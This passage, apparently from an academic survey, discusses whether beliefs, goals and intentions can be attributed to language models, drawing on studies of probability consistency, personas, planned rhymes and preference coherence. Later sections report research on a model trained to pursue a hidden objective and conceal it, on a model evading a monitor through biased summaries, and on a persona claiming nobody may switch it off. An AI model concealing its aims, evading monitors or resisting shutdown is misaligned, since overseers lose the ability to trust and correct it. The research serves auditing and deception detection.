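| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The belief barely affects the decision when β is small, but with a large β the model acts almost as if it followed a strict rule.

The researchers estimated these numbers separately for nine language models in each domain, then used the fifth of the cases they had kept back for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others. For example, they inferred *z* from the three judgements of likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

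### How well one number predicts behaviour

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² is roughly the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions explain.

| Test | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
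| Predicting responses to familiar prompts in new cases | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, R² of 0.6 to 0.9 | Much lower scores |
| Predicting decisions with a new kind of terms, in a new domain, or both | Concordance close to 1, R² of about 0.6 to 0.8 | Clearly worse than with familiar prompts |
| Predicting from the model's stated probability alone | Over 90% as good as using all its other responses, for the best models | Much less of the predictive power |
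| Following the stated terms | Close to the instructed thresholds | Thresholds vary with how the prompt presents the decision |

(The scores in the first two rows aren't directly comparable, because the harder tests included only decisions on stated terms.)

Giving each case a second number, or allowing more complicated curves, made almost no difference to the predictions. This is good evidence that one quantity explains most of what the responses have in common. The researchers also checked whether the decisions contained information about the truth that was missing from *z*. If a model recommended screening more often for sick patients than for healthy ones with the same *z*, something besides its inferred belief would be influencing its decisions. They found little such influence in the most capable models.

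The results for weaker models show that a model can be predictable without being coherent. For example, a model might give an event a probability of 60% but reject a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. By the model's own estimate, the bet has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. If the model regularly rejects such bets unless its degree of belief is above 70%, an observer can learn this and predict its choices. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. This might reflect caution about risk, so they don't call it irrational. They suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief, though perhaps not ones that correspond exactly to the probabilities the models state.

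The study covers only questions with two possible answers and decisions that the model makes once. The researchers also excluded every case in which any of a model's 16 responses was in the wrong format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the comparison may make some weaker models look better than they are. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

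A sceptic could point out that a simple risk calculator would do very well on the medical prompts if someone entered the terms of each decision. It would turn the patient's age and blood pressure into a probability and compare this with the threshold, but few people would say it *believed* the patient was ill. Unlike the calculator, language models have to work out from ordinary text what each prompt requires, which takes a much wider range of abilities. But neither the calculator nor the models need many mutually consistent beliefs to succeed.

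### Comparing different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model uses one belief consistently in many ways, whereas Davidson's consistency requirement is mainly about whether many beliefs fit together.

In one of their Werewolf games, two of the eight players are werewolves. The model receives the information available to Alex, the doctor, including that the werewolves have killed a villager. Both werewolves must therefore be among the other six players, so coherent probabilities for those six add up to 2. Suppose a model gives each of the six a probability of 0.5 and makes every decision accordingly. It uses its belief about each player consistently, but its probabilities add up to 3 instead of 2. Researchers could detect this incoherence by asking the 16 questions about every player instead of just one.

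Tests of this kind compare a model's answers with equations that all coherent probabilities satisfy, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probabilities of two events should add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. If a model gives 0.5 for rain, 0.4 for wind, 0.3 for both and 0.7 for at least one, the first sum is 0.9 and the second is 1.0. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that the language models of the time often violated such equations, with systematic errors that resembled people's.

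Later studies that Smolin and Wilder cite also report inconsistencies. Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language models' probabilistic beliefs are not consistently Bayesian, and Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated confidence doesn't align with their actions. These findings are compatible with high prediction scores, because Smolin and Wilder let each prompt have its own threshold and allowed for random variation, whereas a direct comparison can count every mismatch as a failure. People also violate the probability axioms but are still fairly predictable.

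The evidence for consistency is therefore stronger for single beliefs than for the background of beliefs as a whole. An interpretationist who cares only about prediction can accept the results for capable models in these three domains. A follower of Davidson would also want to know whether a model that thinks Jamie is probably a werewolf lowers its probabilities for the other players.

### Saying something and denying that one believes it

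The English philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Someone who says it is raining normally implies that they believe it, and the second half denies this. Moore's paradox concerns consistency between what people say and the beliefs they attribute to themselves, which neither logic nor the probability axioms require.

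Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity of Moore-type sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They attributed these invented statements to a speaker called Robin and asked whether what she said made sense. For comparison, they replaced the ending with the coherent "but that's okay" or the contradictory "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the Moore-type sentences less often than the coherent ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do.

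Rewording the sentence or inserting material in the middle made little difference to the models' judgements, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, so she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. The models then accepted the whole sentence more often, by an average of 40 percentage points when they answered directly and 53 when they reasoned first, compared with increases of 15 and 6 points for the coherent sentence.

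Zheng and colleagues then described 12 situations to each model and asked how likely Robin would be to say various things in each. Separately, they gave the models one of her sentences and asked how likely she was to be in each situation. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that something is true but she believes it is false, like someone who has read good inspection reports on a glass walkway and still expects it to give way. Many of the models judged that she would never say Moore's kind of sentence in this situation, but when told that she had said it, the same models judged that she might well be in this situation.

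Each model's two sets of judgements ought to match, since a situation in which a speaker would never say something can't explain why she said it. When the models answered directly, they accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. When they reasoned first, they accepted 27% to 58%. The models from one family mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, as did Claude Haiku 5.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it by thinking about the speaker. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger models may behave differently.

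These are judgements about Robin, so they don't show whether the models believe what they assert. But chatbots can also come close to Moore's paradox. If a chatbot tells a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and later adds that language models have no beliefs, it implies that it doesn't believe what it said. An interpreter could take the denial as the model's mistaken belief about itself, or as a phrase the model learned to produce because human raters rewarded it. To decide, she would have to look at what else the model says about itself and whether the denial affects anything it does.

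### The model, the conversation or the persona

To measure consistency, researchers have to decide which outputs belong to the same believer. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan separates the bare language model from the assistant that engineers build around it. The bare model predicts how a text is likely to continue. It should put the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the text is a guidebook, but it may have to put the tower in Lyon when the text is a story about a spy with a false alibi. Being able to continue both texts doesn't mean the model contradicts itself.

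An assistant can also play more than one character. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the language model Qwen 3 32B the kind of conversation that gradually leads models to claim to be conscious. They asked "who are you?" ten times, and each time the model called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored activations from the model's earlier replies towards those of its usual assistant character. When they asked ten more times, it called itself a "language model" every time. A researcher who pooled the 20 answers would conclude that the model was evenly divided about what it is, although the answers within each set of ten agreed.

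Taking the most common answer can make matters worse. Suppose that a model plays three characters, each of which gives consistent answers:

| | The model is conscious | Nobody may switch off a conscious being | Nobody may switch off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | No | Yes | No |
| "Ghost in the machine" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruthless villain | Yes | No | No |
| **Most common answer** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

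The most common answers are that the model is conscious, that nobody may switch off a conscious being, and that someone may switch off the model. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that nobody may switch off the model. Goldstein relies on a similar effect in his proof that next-word predictors give incoherent answers.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks which system a user is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin report that he wants a candidate to last through a conversation and to have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, among other things. He rejects the trained model partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. He also rejects the individual computer, because a company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and each machine also handles other conversations. He chooses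 the *thread*, a series of computations linked by the record of a single conversation, which can continue even if the company switches models partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count a new mind when the model changes. Researchers gave the model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and it might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit" instead. Similarly, a second model that contradicts what the first one wrote may never have had the belief behind the earlier statement.

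They also take seriously the view that the believer is a *persona*, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. On one version, each persona in each conversation is a separate mind. On another, the parts of the model that produce a persona form one mind, which is active in every conversation where the persona appears.

Treating each persona as a separate believer makes consistency easier to achieve, as dividing a mind into fragments does, so it too needs support beyond the fact that it removes contradictions. Research on personas provides some support. Researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to traits such as flattery and malice, and can change a model's character by shifting its activations along them. In one study, the activations for 275 roles, including "librarian", "ghost" and "demon", differed mainly along a small number of directions.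 Beckmann and Butlin think there is partial evidence for at least three stable personas: the assistant, an "evil" character, and one that claims to be conscious.

How researchers should interpret probes depends on whether they attribute beliefs to the model or to a persona. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones depended on the persona. A probe that classifies a claim as true may therefore show what the active persona takes to be true, and it may give a different result for another persona of the same model. But in another study, models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same representations of what is true, so a model that writes as Charles Darwin may be more like an actor than a second believer.

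Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge a problem with the persona view. When a conversation changes a model's persona, the new persona still has access to everything the system stored earlier in the conversation, including representations that work like beliefs and intentions. If the new persona is a new mind, it begins with another mind's memories. One could say instead that a single mind has changed character drastically, as people do after some brain injuries.

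Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the conversation rather than on the model itself. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from which passage it was continuing. For instance, if a model reasoned its way to suspecting Jamie in one passage, its later answers would reflect this. A model's responses were also usually easier to predict from other responses that followed the same passage than from ones that followed a different passage, though the latter still predicted them better than chance.

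Both the model and the conversation therefore seem to matter. What a model learned in training, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, can show up in nearly all its conversations. A conclusion it reaches by reasoning, such as that Jamie is a werewolf, may belong to only one conversation, but it still depends on a background that the conversations share, including what werewolves are, how the game works and why people lie. A conversation can thus be the right unit for attributing a new belief even if it doesn't supply the whole background.

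### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to set aside whether language models have genuine beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if one can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers offers it only as a definition of quasi-belief, so a representationalist can agree that a model has quasi-beliefs and deny that it has beliefs. He thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it is too inconsistent to have any on some subjects.

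Replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" doesn't avoid Davidson's argument about background beliefs. Representationalists can resist the constitutive version of that argument by denying that an interpreter could discover every belief. They can't make this reply about quasi-beliefs, which by definition exist only where behaviour supports the interpretation. If Davidson is right that an interpreter can identify one belief only as part of a rich and largely consistent set, then a model without such a set has no quasi-beliefs either. A researcher who reports a quasi-belief to avoid controversy claims less about the model's mind, but she is still committed to the model having whatever background is required for interpretation.

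## Whether a single goal can be attributed to a network

A goal is harder to attribute than a belief. Researchers can check the labels for a truth probe against the world, but they have no such external check on what a system wants. They have to infer its goal from its behavior, which also depends on its beliefs. Suppose a chess program gives up its queen. It may want to win and believe that the sacrifice wins, or it may want to lose and believe that the sacrifice loses. An observer who knew either the goal or the belief could infer the other from the move, but could not infer both from the move alone.

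### One move and many explanations

Most accounts of action rely on the principle that agents do what they believe will bring about what they want, and Friedman and Duede include a version of it among the conditions for desire. When beliefs come in degrees, the principle becomes a rule for valuing actions. Let *p* be the program's credence that it will win after a certain move, and let utility be a number for how much it wants an outcome. Ignoring draws, the value of the move is

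*p* × utility of winning + (1 − *p*) × utility of losing.

| | Program that wants to win | Program that wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of winning | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of losing | 0 | 1 |
| Credence that it will win if it gives up the queen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Credence that it will win if it keeps the queen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Value of giving up the queen** | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| **Value of keeping the queen** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

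Each move has the same value in both programs. In general, if an observer replaces every credence *p* with 1 − *p* and swaps the two utilities, each move keeps its value. Watching more games therefore doesn't help her identify the goal if she can assign any beliefs she likes.

She can choose between the two explanations only by considering what else the program believes. Suppose it represents that the opponent must capture the queen, that its rook can then give checkmate, and that a player who gives checkmate wins. The belief that the sacrifice loses contradicts these. Someone could defend the second explanation by saying that the program has the rule backwards and thinks a player who gives checkmate loses. But then the state she calls "losing" becomes active whenever the program checkmates its opponent, so it would be more natural to say that the state represents winning. The language model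 that applied "Italy" to everything French was a similar case.

Other explanations need different evidence. For example, the program might want to get rid of its queen, which the observer can test by setting up a position in which keeping the queen wins. She still has to assume that the program can find the winning move, because a program that wanted to win but missed that move might also give up its queen.

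In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to separate belief from desire by using many choices. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care how a coin lands. Someone offers her tea if it lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, or the reverse. If *p* is her credence in heads and she is indifferent between the offers, then

*p* × tea + (1 − *p*) × coffee = *p* × coffee + (1 − *p*) × tea,

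where "tea" and "coffee" stand for their utilities. This simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(tea − coffee) = 0, so *p* must be 0.5. An observer can then use the coin to measure how much she wants other things, and use those utilities to measure her other credences. Davidson took Ramsey's method as a model for his own theory of interpretation.

The method requires the woman's preferences to be consistent from one choice to the next, and it assumes she believes she will get the drink she has been promised. Without that second assumption, an observer could again reverse her beliefs and desires together. As Chalmers notes, there is no obvious absolute scale for the strength of a desire, so the utilities the method assigns have meaning only in comparison with one another.

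### Maps and destinations

Access to a network's activations might make the problem easier, because researchers could look for the belief and the goal separately. Philosophers call a state *descriptive* if its function is to match the world, and *directive* if its function is to make the world match it. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome even when conditions vary. To do that, the system normally has to track those conditions too. A state that always triggered the same movement would need no other states, but it would hardly explain why the system reaches its destination from a new starting point.

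*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating to a target on a two-dimensional grid. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a model may pursue the target but lack the skill to reach it, or may go there only as a means to some other aim. GPT-OSS-20B's success varied predictably with the difficulty of the grid and held up when the researchers changed the grid in ways that didn't affect difficulty. However, objects that resembled goals influenced its route.

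The researchers then used probes to reconstruct where the model represented itself and the target. The maps were coarse but usually put both close to their true positions. The model's moves broadly fitted the maps, and errors in the maps accounted for a substantial share of its apparent failures. For example, if a model represents the target two squares to the left of its real position and walks to that square, it has probably pursued the right goal with a false belief.

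This is good evidence for attributing a belief and a goal together. But the probes found the target's position, which a model trying to avoid the target would also have to represent. The model moves towards that position, which suggests that it is a destination. The researchers also knew which goal to look for, because they had given the model the task.

### Intentions and planned rhymes

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether researchers have already found something like intentions in language models. He checks two kinds of internal state against five typical features of human intentions, several of which he takes from Michael Bratman. He also discusses the paper on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*).

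One of his candidates is the function vector, described by Eric Todd and colleagues in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", a language model can continue with "down". Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of the few components that mattered most for such a task and added these averages together. They could then insert the resulting list of numbers while the model processed a single word with no examples. With the vector for opposites, the model responds to "common" with "rare". Other vectors make it translate words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries.

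His other candidate is the planned rhyme. For example, a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line of its poem about a carrot. That representation made "rabbit" a likely ending and influenced the words before it.

| Feature of intentions | Evidence in its favour | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive function**: it serves to bring something about | Activating either kind of state produces the matching output | Training may have selected the state for predicting text, and it may only describe the text while the model is still reading the prompt |
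| **Distance in time**: it can concern the future | Either can affect words at least ten positions later | People can form intentions about next summer or their retirement |
| **Abstraction**: it can leave details open | A function vector specifies a task, such as finding opposites, without specifying the answer | It is unclear how abstract these states can become |
| **Commitment**: it settles on one option and tends to last | The representation of "rabbit" strongly favours that ending | Representations of "habit" and "grab it" are active at the same time and also influence the line |
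| **Planning**: it guides the choice of means and limits other intentions | The need for a rhyme activates suitable words, and the chosen word shapes the rest of the line | The research on function vectors did not look for such relations |

Williams concludes that the states resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that there may be no simple answer to whether they are intentions. They fall furthest short on commitment. A woman may want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but if she is rational she won't intend to do both. But in the model, several incompatible endings affect the line together, and the final word depends partly on a random draw. In ten attempts, it might write "rabbit" seven times and something else three times.

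Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives in mind. A traveller may choose a route partly because it lets her switch to a train if her flight is cancelled, so her Plan B affects how she carries out Plan A. This is a fair reply to the point that "habit" influences the line. It is less convincing about the random draw, because people normally turn to Plan B when something goes wrong, whereas the model can end with "habit" even though nothing stopped it from writing "rabbit".

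Later experiments support the evidence for planning but suggest that the amount of planning varies among models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it examined, though it was weaker. Its experiments tried to change the intended rhyme by adding to a model's activations the average difference between activations for texts with different rhymes. This worked reliably at the last word of the first line in every model, but at the line break only in some. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it found clear evidence of a plan at the line break only in the largest model. The line break is the better place to look for a plan, because a probe that succeeds at the last word of the first line may have detected only how that word sounds.

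The evidence for abstraction has weakened. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A vector for opposites may therefore represent something closer to "continue this kind of list with an opposite" than a general aim of finding opposites. They also identified other vectors that represented concepts more stably.

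The five features also show how much of Davidson's background an intention may need. On Bratman's account, intentions belong to a system of plans, in which each intention limits the others and requires further intentions about how to carry it out. A state that passed the tests for commitment and planning would therefore be accompanied by other intentions largely consistent with it. A function vector could still be directive and abstract without these other intentions, just as a thermostat's setting is directive without them.

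### A hidden objective

Planned rhymes last for a line. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a more general goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by training one into a language model and asking other researchers to find it. The goal concerned reward models, which developers use in fine-tuning to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. The training had three parts:

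1. The model learned from synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.
3. It also learned not to reveal this objective when someone asked about it.

The trained model exploited both the biases it had been rewarded for exploiting and others it had only read about. This is the best reason to attribute one goal to it rather than a collection of habits. A learned habit of putting chocolate in recipes would not explain why it followed a different bias that appeared only in the documents. The model would follow that bias if it wanted high scores from reward models and believed what the documents said about them. Marks and colleagues could work out the goal because they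 had implanted the beliefs themselves. One could still say that the model had learned to play the kind of assistant the documents led it to expect, without wanting high scores.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Since this team lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

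The successful teams identified the goal by questioning the model and searching its training data, as well as by examining its internal states, using sparse autoencoders to divide its activations into units. Researchers usually find out what one of these units represents by looking at the texts that activate it. If the same unit is active when a model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it processes text about the biases of reward models, an investigator has a strong clue, but she gets it by relating the unit's activity to the model's behaviour and to documents. The unit might represent reward models without representing high scores as something to aim for.

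In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective compared eight techniques. One, which also used evidence from behaviour, relied on the model's ability to write for more than one character. The model had been trained to be secretive when writing as the assistant, so the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation, where it could reveal information that the assistant would conceal.

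The experiment shows that investigators can find a goal when they have enough evidence of several kinds. Finding this goal was easier than it would be in many real cases, because the training data contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A goal that arose as a side effect of ordinary training might leave no such record.

### How consistent a model's preferences are

Another approach is to ask a model to choose between outcomes and see whether its answers form a consistent ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for variation in the model's answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers *A* to *B* is

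P(*A* over *B*) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If *A* has an average utility of 1, *B* has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *A* with a probability of Φ(1), or about 0.84. Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' choices fitted such utilities well, and that they fitted better in more capable models. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they improve.

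*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies), and the fit held up. The fitted utilities correctly predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the choices left out of the fitting, with an average of 94.4%. But the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap", which would be hard to interpret. If a model says it prefers an outcome but makes no effort to bring it about, it may not want the outcome, or it may not believe its efforts would have any effect, and asking about its preferences doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

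In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting a utility function well to a fixed set of choices shows little about whether the chooser has coherent values. Suppose a model prefers a clinic with a nurse to a new library, but prefers the library to a clinic with a nurse and a doctor. A utility function can represent these choices by ranking the better clinic last, because it can assign any number to each outcome. But a desire for better health care wouldn't explain these choices. If the model also prefers the better clinic when it compares the two clinics directly, its preferences are circular.

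To look for such failures, they took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing only the feature that made it worth choosing. They had another language model and human reviewers check these "ladders", and kept 100. They then paired all seven versions of each outcome with 30 other statements and asked the model to choose 20 times for each pair. For each ladder and statement, the model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one, which made 3,000 tests per model.

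| Model | Passed without written reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models were more coherent when they reasoned before answering, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one both with and without this reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

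A single small dip makes a set of seven results fail the test, even if the model otherwise responds to the improvements. But a set also passes if the model rejects or accepts every version of the outcome, which doesn't show whether it distinguishes between them. Results in random order would almost never pass, since seven different numbers have 5,040 possible orders and only one of them rises throughout. So the models' choices depend on the features that Ajayi and colleagues varied, though less regularly than one would expect from a settled set of values.

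Mistakes also make it harder to attribute a goal, because an agent may choose something it doesn't want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates preferences and errors together. It assumes that a model usually favours options with higher utility but sometimes lapses and picks at random. Suppose a model chooses *A* over *B* 70% of the time. It may weakly prefer *A*, or it may very strongly prefer *A* but lapse 60% of the time and pick *A* in half of those lapses (0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7). Making *A* much more attractive would help to distinguish these cases, since it should raise the figure in the first and hardly change it in the second. The paper uses 15 kinds of choice, and notes that no single test is enough to infer all of a model's preferences.

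Inconsistent answers about preferences aren't always evidence about the model's own goals. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' judgements of what a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a clock, she should pay 10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' judgements didn't fit any single utility function. This is primarily a failure to form consistent beliefs about someone else, and a model could fail in this way even if its only goal were to help that person.

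The consistency requirement applies to goals much as it does to beliefs. If a model's choices between clinics and libraries follow no pattern, saying that it wants the clinic doesn't help predict what it will choose next. But we can still attribute some goals to a model despite the failures that Ajayi and colleagues found, just as we can to people with circular preferences. Their results give more reason to doubt that a single ranking covers everything a model values than to doubt that it has any preferences.

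### Deception

Calling a statement deceptive attributes both a belief and an aim to the speaker. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. If a model tells a tourist that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, the statement is false, but whether it is deceptive depends on why the model produced it.

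| What the model believes | What it aims at | How to describe its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Lyon | Informing the tourist | An honest mistake |
| The tower is in Paris | Sending the tourist to the wrong city | Deception |
| The tower is in Paris | Playing a dishonest guide in a story | A performance |
| The tower is in Paris | Nothing that concerns the tourist's beliefs | A conditioned response |

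A true answer can also be intended to deceive. If the model believed that the tower was in Lyon and said "Paris" to mislead the tourist, the attempt would fail.

Smith and colleagues borrow a classification of deception in animals to explain conditioned responses. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to play in the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. An observer could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by checking if it changes its behaviour when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit.

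Planning is hard to distinguish from reflex in a language model too. In one study that Smith and colleagues discuss, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to summarise other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write more critically about applicants of some nationalities. Its summaries could be the same in either case. To decide, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

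Role-play makes it hard to identify a model's aim. Researchers who want examples of deception often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages it, because the usual assistant character rarely deceives anyone. The model may then take the prompt as a request to play a part and have no aim of giving anyone a false belief.

The model's belief is also uncertain, because it may differ between conversations. One way to catch a lie is to ask the model a question in a neutral conversation, then ask it again in a situation that gives it a motive to lie. Different answers, such as "Paris" and then "Lyon", suggest a lie only if the model believed the same thing both times. Smith and colleagues show that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model with fragmented beliefs could give both answers sincerely.

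Evidence from within the second conversation would be more useful. Suppose the model tells the tourist to go to Lyon, but books its own user a flight to Paris to photograph the tower. The model then appears to still believe that the tower is in Paris, despite the prompt. If it also changes its story when the tourist mentions a map, it is probably keeping track of what he believes. Each further test makes deception a better explanation, but also relies on attributing more beliefs and aims to the model.

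These problems affect probes for deception as much as they affect people reading transcripts. To test a probe, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough. Researchers who look only for lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false, don't need to identify the model's aim, but they still need to identify its beliefs. A model's written reasoning can provide good labels at present, but may not always do so. Training a model to deceive gives researchers control over its history, but they still have to establish what it believes and wants afterwards, as Marks and colleagues did by testing biases they had never rewarded.
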